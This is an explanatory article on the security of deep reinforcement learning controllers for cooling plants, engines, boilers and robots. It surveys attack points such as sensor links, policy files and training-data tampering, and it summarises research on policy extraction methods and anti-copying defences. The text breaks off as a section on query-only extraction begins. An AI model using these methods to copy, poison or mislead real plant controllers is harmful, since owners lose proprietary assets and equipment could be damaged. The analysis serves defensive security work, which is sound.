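# Security risks of deep reinforcement learning in industrial control: unauthorised use, leaked sensor information and physical damage

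## How learned controllers run cooling systems, engines and robots

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. It became known through programs that play video games and Go, and engineers have since applied it to industrial control. The trained network reads a machine's sensors and, every few minutes or many times a second, sets values such as the water temperature in a cooling plant or how long a fuel injector stays open. The main appeal is saving money. A large cooling plant has a dozen or so settings that affect one another, and operators usually fix them by rules drawn from experience. A trained network can sometimes find a combination that costs less to run.

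A learned controller is software that operates physical equipment. Anyone who obtains a working copy without the owner's permission (policy theft, also known as model extraction) could run it on another plant, study it for facts about the owner's sensors, or use it to find inputs that cause the original to damage equipment. How serious each risk is depends on what the controller reads, what it commands and what systems its commands pass through before they reach the machinery.

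### One turn of the loop

A chiller is a refrigeration machine that cools water, which pumps then carry through a building to absorb heat. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that ran the chiller plants of two large sites. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems.

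One cooling system's controller received 50 readings every five minutes, including water temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine was on or off. Such a set of readings is called the *state*. The *policy* turns the state into an *action*, which in this case was a set of twelve commands, such as temperature targets and the number of pumps to run. The plant then responded to these commands while the weather and the occupants also affected conditions. The *reward* at the end of each interval was the negative of the energy the plant had used, so using less energy gave a higher reward.

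The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects over one run. Textbooks usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, giving r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a saving now counts for more than the same saving next week. Luo and colleagues set γ to 1 and ended the sum after a fixed period, in part because facility managers find this easier to understand than discounting. Either way, training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The total matters more than any single reward because actions can have bad effects later. One rule in the trial kept chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off to save power is a mistake if the remaining machines cannot carry the load until it may start again.

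A controller is trained only to maximise its reward, so a careless reward produces a bad controller. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built a policy for hotel cooling valves with a reward that weights comfort at 0.4 and energy at 0.6 and deducts for large valve movements. They removed the bonus for using less energy than expected because it rewarded a closed valve while the rooms overheated.

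A controller that learns by trial and error also needs a safe place to make mistakes. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* that a bad experiment on a live plant can overheat a critical facility. Engineers therefore train mostly on recorded logs or in a simulator, which may itself be a neural network fitted to the logs. These logs and simulators are valuable files in their own right, and somebody has to store them.

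### From the command to the moving part

A policy outputs a number, which other equipment must turn into motion. In the chiller trial, one of the policy's twelve commands set the target temperature, or *setpoint*, for water leaving a chiller, anywhere from 40 to 52°F. The building management system, the computer that ordinarily runs the plant, receives the setpoint first, applies its own safety checks and may change it. The setpoint then goes to the chiller's local controller. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, a PID controller there compares the setpoint with the sensor's reading and changes the compressor speed to close the gap.

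A PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller adds up the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a gain that an engineer has tuned. The policy does not directly control the compressor, which is the *actuator*, the part that acts physically on the plant.

Other policies control the actuator directly. The hotel policy of Ali and colleagues outputs a valve position between 0 and 100%, as a simple feedback loop does in an ordinary building. Fixed rules, which are not learned, then limit how the valve responds. One prevents any command from moving the valve more than ten percentage points from its last executed position. Another makes the valve hold still for three cycles and ignores changes under 2%. A malfunctioning policy would therefore need at least ten five-minute cycles to move a valve from shut to fully open, which gives an operator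 some time to notice.

An attacker who controls a setpoint policy can choose only a bad target, which the local controller will pursue within any limits the manufacturer built in. With a direct policy, a bad action causes a bad movement immediately, unless a rule such as the hotel's rate limit restricts it. Some controllers combine the two kinds. The chiller controller chose temperature setpoints, but it could also decide how many pumps and cooling towers to run, which gave it direct control over switching heavy equipment.

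### Cooling plants

BCOOLER, the controller built by Luo and colleagues, uses ten neural networks to predict what would happen if the plant took a given action in its present state. It has no network that maps a state straight to an action, as the textbook design does, and this difference matters to anyone thinking about copying it. The ten networks have the same design but different starting weights. Each outputs 25 predictions, one for energy use and 24 for quantities that must stay within limits, such as the temperature of the supply water.

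For each decision, the program generates up to 100,000 candidate actions that respect 59 constraints on the commands. It feeds each candidate, together with the current state, to the ten networks. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and their standard deviation, σ, measures the uncertainty. The program discards any candidate for which the predicted value plus σ exceeds a limit. From the rest, it picks the one with the lowest sum of predicted energy and σ, so that an uncertain saving counts for less than a sure one. In 5% of decisions, it subtracts σ instead of adding it and draws at random, favouring low totals, because trying promising but unfamiliar actions yields better data for the next round of training.

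The team chose this search because so many interlocking constraints are hard to build into a single policy network. BCOOLER's policy is therefore the networks, rules and search combined. A thief who took only the network files would be able to make the predictions but would lack the 59 rules that keep the commands acceptable.

The live tests were careful by the standards of the field. BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days, so that both operated under similar weather and occupancy. The team discarded the two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the controllers only within each group. Each test lasted three months. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at a university campus and 13% less at a mixed-use building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, and it kept within the comfort limits about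 as often as Trane's controller.

Trane had tuned its own rules to prepare the sites for the experiment, so the gain over an average plant could be larger. But the savings shrank in hot weather and at high load, when machines run near capacity and there is little left to optimise. Both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the savings might be smaller over a full summer. The team could not tell which design choices produced the gain, because isolating one would have meant running two versions side by side for longer than the trial allowed.

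BCOOLER learned to compensate for a calibration fault in one particular plant, and the fault showed in its commands. The constraint limited the water temperature to 45°F as measured by a master sensor, but the sensor inside a chiller sometimes read 2°F higher. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which looks like a violation but produced water at the permitted 45°F by the master sensor's reading. Anyone who could watch those commands, or run a copy of the policy, would have had evidence about the state of the owner's sensors.

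The rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER's recommendations had no effect until the operator of the building management system turned a switch. Control returned to the rule-based controller automatically if a constraint violation exceeded a tolerance or if BCOOLER produced no action. Either company could also stop BCOOLER by hand, after which Trane had to turn the switch again to restart it. These safeguards cover malfunction well, but they do less against someone who keeps every reading and command within the tolerances.

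The evidence since 2022 is thinner than the number of papers might suggest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses BCOOLER as its example of commercial cooling and classifies the evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. The survey excludes Google's data-centre cooling unless a public primary source establishes that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control, in which a program plans ahead with an explicit model. That seems a little strict, since Luo and colleagues, including several Google and DeepMind staff, call their algorithm similar to the one that controlled cooling in Google's data centres. But a remark in a paper about another system is weak support for the 40% saving that later authors repeat, and the two building trials are better evidence.

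The hotel project is the most detailed recent case, but its policy does not yet control any equipment. It runs in *shadow* on 104 units, where it receives live readings and issues commands that the system logs but never executes. Ali and colleagues state that they have not established comfort or energy results on a real building, and they argue that only an active pilot could show that the policy beats the existing controls. They describe the few earlier deployments as policies that engineers trained offline and updated from the cloud, and their comparison table lists BCOOLER as frozen with periodic updates. That description is only loosely accurate, since Luo's team retrained BCOOLER daily on all data up to the day before. The frequency matters for security because each retraining is another chance for bad data to enter.

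Other recent work is further from deployment. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a policy that regulates the flow of chilled water through four chillers serving nine buildings at an Australian university. It reports power savings of up to 28% against a rule-based baseline and 8% against a version of the policy without the rolling look-ahead. These are best-case experimental results and are not directly comparable with those of Luo's alternate-day trial. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated a policy for industrial air compressors in simulation and found savings of about 4% over the controller installed on the real system. They describe the adoption of reinforcement learning in industrial control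 as limited.

Electricity grids show the same pattern. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that work in real environments is relatively rare and comes mainly from low-risk settings such as building energy management. Operators sensibly try learned control first where a mistake does little harm, such as leaving an office too warm. As a result, the best field evidence comes from the plants where an attack would do the least damage.

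### Engines, and boilers

Engine controllers have less room for error and far less time to act. An early application of learned control was the throttle valve, a flap that regulates the flow of gas or fluid. A spring and a damper act on the flap, its response is strongly nonlinear, and conventional controllers need slow manual tuning. In *Learning Throttle Valve Control Using Policy Search* (2013), Bischoff, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, most of them at Bosch, examined whether reinforcement learning could spare engineers that work.

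Bischoff and his co-authors used a method called PILCO, which learns a model of how the device responds and accounts for the model's uncertainty when planning, so it needs little data. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) reports that the model used the flap angle, its angular velocity and the input to the actuator. The designers deliberately made the penalty asymmetric, so that it fell quickly as the flap neared its target and rose steeply as soon as the flap overshot. They tested the resulting policies in simulation and in bench tests on a physical valve. PILCO builds its model from Gaussian processes, a statistical technique, rather than deep neural networks, so the study is more a forerunner of today's controllers than an example of one.

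A hydrogen-diesel engine is the clearest current example. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Control for Hydrogen Diesel Dual-Fuel Engines*, Sharma, Winkler and colleagues (2025) converted one cylinder of a 4.5-litre, four-cylinder Cummins engine to burn both fuels. Hydrogen cuts carbon dioxide and soot, but it burns in complicated ways that can cause abnormal combustion at high load. The team replaced the production control unit with laboratory hardware, which let them command every injection.

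The researchers first ran the engine with pseudo-random commands for 85,000 consecutive cycles and recorded its output. They fitted a neural network to these records as a model of the engine, with an error below 4.6% on data not used for fitting. The policy learned by trial and error entirely within this model. The policy's state has 16 numbers: recent measurements of load, nitrogen oxides and the rate at which cylinder pressure rises; changes in the first two; the load the operator wants and its difference from the actual load; and eight internal values from the engine model. Its action has four numbers: how long to inject diesel, how long to inject hydrogen, when to start the main diesel injection, and how much time to leave between a small first injection and the main one. These commands control injection directly, rather than setting a target for a conventional controller.

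The reward favoured accurate load tracking, low emissions and, to protect the engine, a gentle pressure rise. Two training algorithms given different constraints produced noticeably different controllers. One burned more hydrogen for the same load, while the other relied more on diesel because its training had allowed higher nitrogen oxide emissions. Someone who copied a policy would therefore get some of its owner's engineering choices as well as its ability to control the engine.

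After training, the team ran a controller that selects among the learned policies on the real engine, on a test bench. A Raspberry Pi 400, an inexpensive general-purpose computer, received measurements over a network link and returned commands in one millisecond, six times faster than a comparable controller that solves a planning problem at every step. During training, exceeding a safety limit brought a heavy penalty, which discourages harmful commands but cannot block them. Blocking them requires an interlock, a protection that stops a command or a machine regardless of the controller's output. Interlock failures and experiments on another engine type, known as HCCI, are covered under physical damage.

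In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) deployed a learned policy that helps run the boilers at four large coal-fired power plants in China. They condensed more than 800 sensor readings and about 100 control variables into a state of 100 to 170 values and an action of 30 to 50, depending on the plant. They trained the policy on one to two years of operating records and a simulator learned from those records. Four fifths of the reward was for combustion efficiency and the rest for lower nitrogen oxide emissions.

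DeepThermal only displays recommended settings, and human operators adjust the boiler. In tests of 60 to 90 minutes at the Nanning power station, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% at three load levels. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a percent on a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. The tests compared efficiency before and after the operators followed the advice, with no parallel run under the old practice, so they are weaker evidence of savings than the chiller trial, which used an alternate-day design. They are still good enough evidence that a learned policy has worked inside a power station.

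### Robots

Robots have the longest association with this kind of learning, since grasping and handling objects are hard to program in advance when the surroundings keep changing. Bischoff, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2014), again including Bosch researchers, made this argument for learning from experience in *Policy search for learning robot control using sparse data*. They adapted PILCO for cases with very little data and tested it in simulation and in the laboratory, where a Robotino, a mobile robot made by the German company Festo, had to learn to pick up an object. The controller moved the robot directly, so it is a direct policy like the engine controller.

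Evidence of routine industrial use is much vaguer. In *The Faults in Our π*s*, an early study of security in deep reinforcement learning, Behzadan and Munir (2018) remarked in passing that robotics applications had already moved beyond academic interest to deployed solutions. They did not include the inputs, commands and operating record that Luo's team published for the chillers, so their remark is not enough to support a claim about attacks on working factory robots.

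### Where an attacker can reach the loop

The systems above differ a good deal, but information takes much the same route through each, passing five places where an outsider could read or change it.

The first is the **sensor link**, which carries readings from the plant to the policy. An attacker with access to this link can learn the plant's states or alter the readings so that the policy acts on false ones. In the hydrogen-diesel rig the link used UDP, a simple network protocol with no built-in check on who sent a message. That is reasonable in a laboratory but a poor choice on a network that strangers can join. Checks for faulty sensors help only partly. BCOOLER's software automatically caught many missing or implausible values, but Luo and colleagues found some problems only by watching its performance closely, even though nobody was trying to hide them.

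A **query interface** is any point where a person or program can submit a state and see the action that comes back. Each submission is a *query*. In the hotel design, the policy runs as a web service on a small computer in the building, and a separate program queries it every five minutes. That computer also hosts other tenants' software. Whether any of them could also send queries depends on how the site sets up its network, and this greatly affects how easily the policy could be copied.

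The **policy file** holds the trained network. Reading it is the most direct way to copy the controller, because the attacker doesn't have to train an imitation. Overwriting it is worse for the plant, because the attacker's controller then replaces the owner's. The hotel system retrains the policy every night and swaps in the new file while the service is running, provided that the candidate scores well enough. An operator can also restore an older version by copying a file back. Anyone who can overwrite this one file can therefore choose the controller, although the fixed rate limit on the valve would still apply.

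The **command link** carries actions from the policy to the local controller or the actuator. Someone who can listen to both this link and the one carrying sensor readings can collect matched pairs of states and actions, which can be used to train a copy of the policy. An attacker who can alter the commands doesn't need to fool the policy or copy it. In the DeepThermal plants, recommendations appear on a screen for a human operator to act on. An experienced boiler operator may well refuse an absurd recommendation, but would find it much harder to catch one that is slightly wrong and within the range of past advice.

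Finally, an attacker could tamper with the **training data** (the logs, the recorded transitions and any simulator built from them) to shape the next version of the policy. They would have this opportunity daily with BCOOLER, nightly with the hotel design and every few months with DeepThermal. Ali and colleagues limited how far a single corrupt reading can shift their temperature forecaster, which is a separate network from the valve policy. They designed these limits for faulty readings, and a patient attacker could supply many slightly wrong readings instead of one very wrong one.

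Behzadan and Munir give a similar list of targets: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the stored experience and the actuator. The environment is a useful addition because an attacker can sometimes change the conditions a sensor measures while the sensor still reports them accurately. Their example is moving obstacles on a road to steer a self-driving car. The reward signal matters in any plant where the controller keeps learning, since falsified energy meter readings would train the policy to choose the wrong actions. They also distinguish *passive* attacks, which observe the policy to infer how it works, from *active* attacks, which change its behaviour. Passive attacks don't affect how the plant runs, so monitoring its performance won't detect them.

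The same paper applies the three standard aims of computer security to a policy. *Confidentiality* means keeping the agent's reward function, training method and learned policy from adversaries. *Integrity* is the ability to learn and act as the designer intended. *Availability* is the ability to train or act when needed. An attack that repeatedly triggered BCOOLER's automatic fallback would mainly damage availability, since the old rules would take over and the owner would lose the savings.

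Policy theft is a breach of confidentiality, and the definition covers the loss of a proprietary asset. It fits the leak of plant information less well, because a sensor that reads 2°F high is a fact about the building, not part of the agent's configuration, even when the policy's commands reveal it. Misleading the original policy until equipment breaks is an attack on integrity. Behzadan and Munir link such attacks to confidentiality, noting that knowledge of a policy's internals can make further attacks more precise and efficient.

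They also distinguish safety from security, which plant engineers may find unfamiliar. Research on *safe* reinforcement learning tries to ensure that a policy does not learn to break its limits, while security research assumes an opponent who wants them broken. A navigation policy with a proof that it avoids collisions can still collide if someone tampers with its sensor input. Much of the protection in the systems described above, from BCOOLER's pessimistic filter to the penalties in the engine's reward, is safety work in this sense and depends on roughly accurate readings. Bezold and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their compressors and want more research on robustness in rare and adversarial situations before they would fully endorse such policies where safety is critical.

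## Copying a controller by watching or running the plant

Policy theft means obtaining, without permission, a copy of a policy that can take in a plant's state and return usable commands. A thief can take the policy file from a server, a backup or the controller's memory. A thief who can't get the file can record what the policy does and train another network to do the same. Computer scientists usually reserve the term *model extraction* for this second method. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks, defines it as cloning a deployed model by repeatedly querying it and observing its outputs.

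A stolen file behaves exactly like the original controller, mistakes included, while an imitation only approximates it. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) points out that different weights can produce the same outputs, so the imitation's weights will almost certainly differ from the original's. But imitation can capture parts of a controller that are missing from the file. Every command from BCOOLER, the chiller controller, had already passed through its 59 rules, so a network trained on the commands would pick up some of the rules' effects.

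### Same return, different actions

There are two common ways to judge a copy. The *return ratio* is the copy's average return divided by the original's, and it measures how well the copy does the job. *Fidelity* is how closely the copy's actions match the original's in the same states. Chen and colleagues require both. In their definition, an attack succeeds if

|E[Σ r(sᵢ, aᵢ\*)] − E[Σ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)]| ≤ δ  and  E[d(a\*, a)] ≤ ξ

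where aᵢ\* is the original's action in state sᵢ, aᵢ is the copy's action, r is the reward, d is a distance between the two sets of actions, and E is the average over chance. The limits δ and ξ set how large a gap in return and in behaviour still counts as success.

A copy can score well on return and badly on agreement, or the reverse. Suppose a plant has two identical chillers, A and B, and needs only one of them on a mild day. If the original always runs A and the copy always runs B, they use the same energy, so the return ratio is 1, but the copy never issues the same command as the original. Now suppose a copy agrees with the original in 287 of the day's 288 five-minute decisions, but at two o'clock on a hot afternoon it switches off a chiller that the original would have kept on. Under a two-hour limit on switching like BCOOLER's, the building overheats and the return is poor, even though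 agreement is 99.7%.

In a real plant, a wrong command from the copy changes the states that follow. The copy may then meet conditions absent from its training data and make further mistakes, a problem researchers call covariate shift. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) gives this as the reason behavioural cloning, the plain supervised learning of recorded states and actions, can be brittle. The formula above does not account for covariate shift, because both sums run over the same sequence of states.

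The return ratio can also be misleading when rewards are negative. BCOOLER's reward was the negative of the energy used, so a copy that used more energy than the original would have a ratio above 1.

Whether return or fidelity matters more depends on what the thief wants. A thief who wants to run a second plant cheaply needs only a controller that achieves a good return. If that plant has different sensors, matching the original's return may even require a quite different policy, as *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) notes. Fidelity matters when the thief wants to predict or mislead the original controller.

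### Learning from a few thousand observations

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) copied policies for CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Their attacker records the state, action, next state and reward at every step without interfering. The attacker also has a replica of the environment, such as a simulator.

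The copying method, Deep Q-Learning from Demonstrations, trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The estimates have to fit the recorded rewards, both one step and ten steps ahead. They also have to rank the original's action, a_E, above the alternatives. The penalty for failing to do so is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

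where l is 0 for the original's action and a fixed margin, 0.8 in this study, for any other. The penalty disappears only when the original's action beats every alternative by at least that margin. After 5,000 training steps on the recordings, the copy practises in the replica and learns from its own experience as well.

Behzadan and Hsu copied policies trained with three algorithms, using 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 recorded steps. A full run in their tests lasts 500 steps, so the smallest recording equals two runs. They show the copies' first 100,000 steps of training, which they acknowledge is too short to reach optimal play. They judged the copies by how useful they were for attacking the original (see *How a copy helps an attacker mislead the original*), and report neither a return ratio nor how often copy and original agreed. The study is good evidence that a rough copy needs few recorded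 steps, but it does not show how many a faithful copy would need.

### Working out how the owner trained the policy

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can run the policy in its normal environment and see its states and actions, but knows nothing about its network or training. Policies from different training algorithms tend to behave differently. The team argues that imitation works much better with the right algorithm, so their attack begins by identifying it.

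The researchers used two simulated tasks, Cart-Pole and the Atari game Pong. For each task, they trained 50 well-performing policies with each of five common algorithms and recorded 50 sequences of actions from every policy. They then trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order and retains information from earlier steps, to identify the algorithm from 200 successive actions. In Cart-Pole, its average accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 20% for random guessing. It recognised PPO in 99% of cases but ACER in only 54%. Accuracy was higher in Pong, which has six possible actions compared with Cart-Pole's two.

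The 82.4% accuracy may be a slight overestimate, because the team split the sequences at random into training and test sets, so a test sequence could come from a policy that had also supplied training sequences. They also tried targets trained with different settings, which is a fairer test. Accuracy was 78 to 80% when they changed the learning rate or the length of training, and 71.6% when they added a layer to the target's network.

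The attacker then trains the copy by *generative adversarial imitation learning*. A discriminator network estimates whether the original or the copy produced a given sequence of states and actions. The copy learns to produce sequences that the discriminator attributes to the original, while the discriminator keeps learning to tell the two apart. If the finished copy earns less reward than the original, the attacker starts another round.

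Chen and colleagues tested this step only in Cart-Pole. In one test, a PPO copy of a PPO policy earned less reward than the original in the first round but matched it in the second, with a return ratio of 1. A PPO copy of an ACER policy never reached the original's reward. Over 30 repetitions, copies had a good chance of reaching high rewards if they were trained with the same family of algorithm as the original, but rarely did otherwise.

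Fidelity was also high. The team gave the PPO original and its copy the same states, sampled 100 actions from each and compared them using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states. A policy trained from scratch with the same algorithm chose quite different actions, which shows experimentally, as the two-chiller example did, that a policy can use the same algorithm and do the job well without being a faithful copy.

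A thief who repeats the training until a copy scores well enough needs a way to measure the copy's return. That takes almost no effort in Cart-Pole, but at a plant the thief would need a good simulator or would have to let a series of bad copies run real machinery. Chen and colleagues also say that extracting a combination of several models is an open problem. BCOOLER is such a combination, with ten networks and a search.

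### Preparing candidates before watching

Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, give the attacker far more knowledge and set a stricter standard for the copy. Its action must stay within a chosen distance ψ of the original's in every state, including states that the attacker never observes:

max over s of ‖π_θ̂(s) − π_θ\*(s)‖ ≤ ψ

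Here θ\* is the original's weights and θ̂ is the attacker's estimate of them. Observations alone cannot guarantee this, so the attacker also needs the network's layout and an approximate version of J(θ), the expected return of a policy with weights θ. Calculating J requires knowing the reward and how the plant responds to commands. The attacker's version of J may be wrong by up to m̄.

The attack relies on a property of training, which adjusts the weights to increase J until no small change helps. At that point the slope of J, written g, is zero. An attacker who knows J well enough can search for such points without seeing the original at all:

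1. Choose sets of weights on a grid with spacing η. At each one, change every weight in turn by a small step c and record how much J changes.
2. Fit a smooth function ĝ to these measured slopes.
3. Use a solver to list the points where ĝ is zero to within its possible error, keeping them at least a distance b apart. Each is a candidate policy.
4. Watch the original and discard every candidate whose action differs from an observed one by more than ψ.

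For each weight, the error in the estimated slope is at most

c·L_g + 2m̄/c + ζ + η(L_ĝ + L_g̃)

The first term is the error from measuring a slope over a finite step, and the second comes from the attacker's imperfect knowledge. The third, ζ, is the worst misfit at the grid points, and the last accounts for possible error between them. Each L limits how fast a slope can change as the weights change: L_g for the true slope, L_ĝ for the fitted one and L_g̃ for the measured one.

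Shrinking the step c reduces one of the first two terms and increases the other, because a smaller step measures the slope more precisely but magnifies any error in J. Their sum is smallest at c = √(2m̄/L_g), where it equals 2√(2m̄L_g). A finer grid cannot reduce that amount, so an attacker with a poor model of the plant has to keep a longer list of candidates.

If the policy's action changes by at most G per unit change in the weights, setting b to ψ/G or less guarantees that at least one candidate meets the standard. Some candidate lies within b of the true weights, so its action can differ by at most G·b, which is no more than ψ. The guarantee holds only if training ended where the slope is zero, so an engineer who stopped early because the controller was already good enough would unknowingly break it.

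Sajid and colleagues tested the attack on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated car that must climb out of a valley. They ran each task 25 times.

| | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted error, ψ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Candidates prepared in advance | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Observations per run | 150 | 150 |
| Candidates left after watching | 1 to 13, average 4.24 | 2 to 23, average 6.13 |
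| Largest error of one surviving candidate | 0.037 | 0.463 |

The pendulum result is impressive for 150 observations, but the mountain-car standard is loose. The force in the usual version of that task ranges from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.55 is more than a quarter of the range. One mountain-car candidate also agreed with the original controller throughout the observed run but exceeded the error limit in other conditions. An attacker cannot tell which remaining candidate is faithful without seeing the original in new conditions.

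The method would also be hard to scale up. The pendulum network has 11 parameters in the paper's notation, and a grid with ten values for each would have 100 billion points. The standard networks that Chen's team copied have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, with more than 4,000 weights between those layers alone.

### Chiller plants, engine units and robots

All three studies ran in simulation. An outsider cannot run somebody else's chiller plant, so the attacker would have to watch it, probably from inside the building's network. At one decision every five minutes, 150 observations take about half a day, 1,000 take three and a half days and 5,000 take more than two weeks. These times are optimistic for the attacker, because BCOOLER set twelve commands from 50 readings, whereas Cart-Pole has only two possible actions. Successive readings from a slow plant are also similar, and a recording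 made in spring doesn't show how the controller behaves in hot summer weather.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes another difficulty. When an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time, an imitator that sees past observations may learn to repeat the previous action. The stronger the correlation, the worse the imitator performs. The study didn't cover chillers, but a setpoint that hardly moves for hours seems likely to cause the same problem. Such a copy would match the recordings almost perfectly but fail when conditions changed. Luo's team also retrained BCOOLER every day, so two weeks of recordings would mix about fourteen slightly different policies.

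Other assumptions are easier to meet. A thief could estimate the reward reasonably well from an energy meter. With the plant's logs as well, the thief could fit a simulator to them, as Sharma's team did for their hydrogen-diesel engine. The logs would also help in copying the controller. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reports that data similar to the target's training data allows high-fidelity copying.

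An engine control unit bought on the open market suits the attacker much better. The buyer can run it on a test bench day and night without anyone noticing, and can measure the injection commands on the wires. At 1,500 revolutions a minute, a four-stroke engine completes 750 cycles a minute, so 5,000 observations take under seven minutes if the policy acts once per cycle.

The state is harder to observe. In the hydrogen-diesel policy, eight of its 16 values come from inside the engine model and would probably never leave the chip. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could ignore hidden values, but two situations that look identical without them might need different injections. An imitator with memory could perhaps recover the missing values if they depend only on earlier measurements and commands. The attack by Sajid and colleagues would be difficult here, because the buyer would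 have to guess how the manufacturer weighted load, emissions and pressure in the reward. The case is partly hypothetical, since the policy ran on laboratory hardware, not in a commercial unit.

How easily an attacker can copy a factory robot's controller depends largely on what data they can get. A visitor can film the arm but cannot see the commands to its motors or the readings from its force sensors. Conventional imitation learning needs both states and actions, so film alone would not be enough for any of these attacks. Someone who buys the same robot, or can read its controller's logs, has a much better chance. Factory robots also repeat the same movements all day, which yields plenty of data about very few states. A copy trained on that data might do the one job well but fail when a part arrives at an odd angle.

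Published research has not come much closer to testing these attacks on plant controllers. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes extraction attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies as still limited. The survey discusses work by Behzadan and Hsu, work by Chen's team, and a newer attack that needs no access to the environment, which belongs under *Copying a controller through queries alone*. All of these used simulated tasks, and the survey summarises the results without repeating the experiments. A replication on a policy that sets many continuous values at once, as plant controllers do, would be more useful than another result in Cart-Pole.

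### Policies designed to resist copying

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, propose a defence that changes the policy itself. The owner trains several policies that can all do the job, and a random draw picks one at the start of each run. An observer cannot see which one is active, so behavioural cloning learns their average:

π_o(a|s) = Σ p(cᵢ|s) · π_cᵢ(a|s)

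where p(cᵢ|s) is the probability that policy cᵢ is the active one in state s. The average of two good policies can be a bad policy. If one goes round a pillar to the left and the other to the right, a copy that chooses a side afresh at every step may dither in front of the pillar. Training encourages this by maximising the ensemble's expected return minus β times the average policy's expected return. A larger β means that the owner gives up more performance to spoil the copy.

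The team tested a pair of policies on a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent loses one point for each step it takes towards a goal in the corner. An optimal policy needs about 9 steps on average. The protected pair needed 16.2, and its clone, trained on a million recorded steps, needed 44.3. For comparison, the team stopped training an ordinary pair early, so that it performed about as well as the protected pair. The ordinary pair and its clone both needed about 16.7 steps, so mixing policies gives no protection unless the owner trains them to resist copying.

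Ordinary randomness probably has the same weakness. Behzadan and Hsu suggest that a policy could choose at random among actions whose expected loss is below a set limit. They did not test the idea, and the inequality in their printed algorithm appears to be reversed, so it would allow actions with high expected loss and exclude those with low expected loss. Even with that corrected, a good clone of a slightly random policy should perform about as well as the original. The thief would mostly just need to collect more data.

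Few plants could accept the protected pair's performance, since it took 1.8 times as many steps as an optimal policy. BCOOLER saved about 9% at the university campus, so a protected version that used 10% more energy than BCOOLER would cancel the benefit. The owner could reduce β to limit this loss, but the copy would then improve. The policies sometimes wasted moves by standing still next to the goal, which is harmless on a grid, but a deliberately poor fuel injection could do harm. Operators would also have more trouble finding faults if the same readings could lead to two different commands.

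A chiller plant also has no natural end to a run, so the owner would have to decide when to change policies. Frequent changes could switch heavy equipment on and off more often. Rare changes would let an observer watch a single policy for long stretches, and the defence assumes an observer with no memory. In preliminary tests, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel trained ensembles against an observer that used a recurrent network to work out which policy was active. The policies became either optimal or badly impaired, and either way the copy performed about as well as the ensemble. Chen's team already uses a recurrent network to tell training algorithms apart. The owner would bear the defence's drawbacks on every run, but it would stop only behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation. It does not cover the adversarial imitation that Chen's team uses or the practice in a replica that Behzadan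 and Hsu rely on.

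## Copying a controller through queries alone

The attacks described so far all depend on the plant in some way. Behzadan and Hsu need recordings of the original controller at work, Chen and colleagues run it in its normal environment, and Sajid's team needs an approximate version of its reward. *Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) requires none of this. Its attacker has only black-box access, which means sending queries and seeing the replies. The attacker has no plant, simulator or recordings, and has not been told what the inputs stand for.

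Zhuang and Nicolae worked at Bosch's AI research centre. In the dissertation that includes this work, *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, Zhuang (2025) names control systems as one of two areas highly relevant to Bosch. The 2024 paper lists BCOOLER, the Bosch throttle valve and the Robotino robot as examples of learned control, but its experiments cover none of them.

### Why the sensor ranges matter

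In the paper's set-up, the policy takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers between −1 and 1, which the plant's equipment would convert into real units. The attacker doesn't know the network's design, the training algorithm, the reward or how the plant responds to commands. They also don't know the range of any input or the *state distribution*, which is how often each range of readings occurs while the policy runs the plant.

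Earlier methods of copying a model without its data came from image recognition, where the input range is known because pixel values run from 0 to 255. An attacker can send random noise or train a second network to generate images, and every query will at least be a valid image. For this reason, the attack does not cover policies that take images as input.

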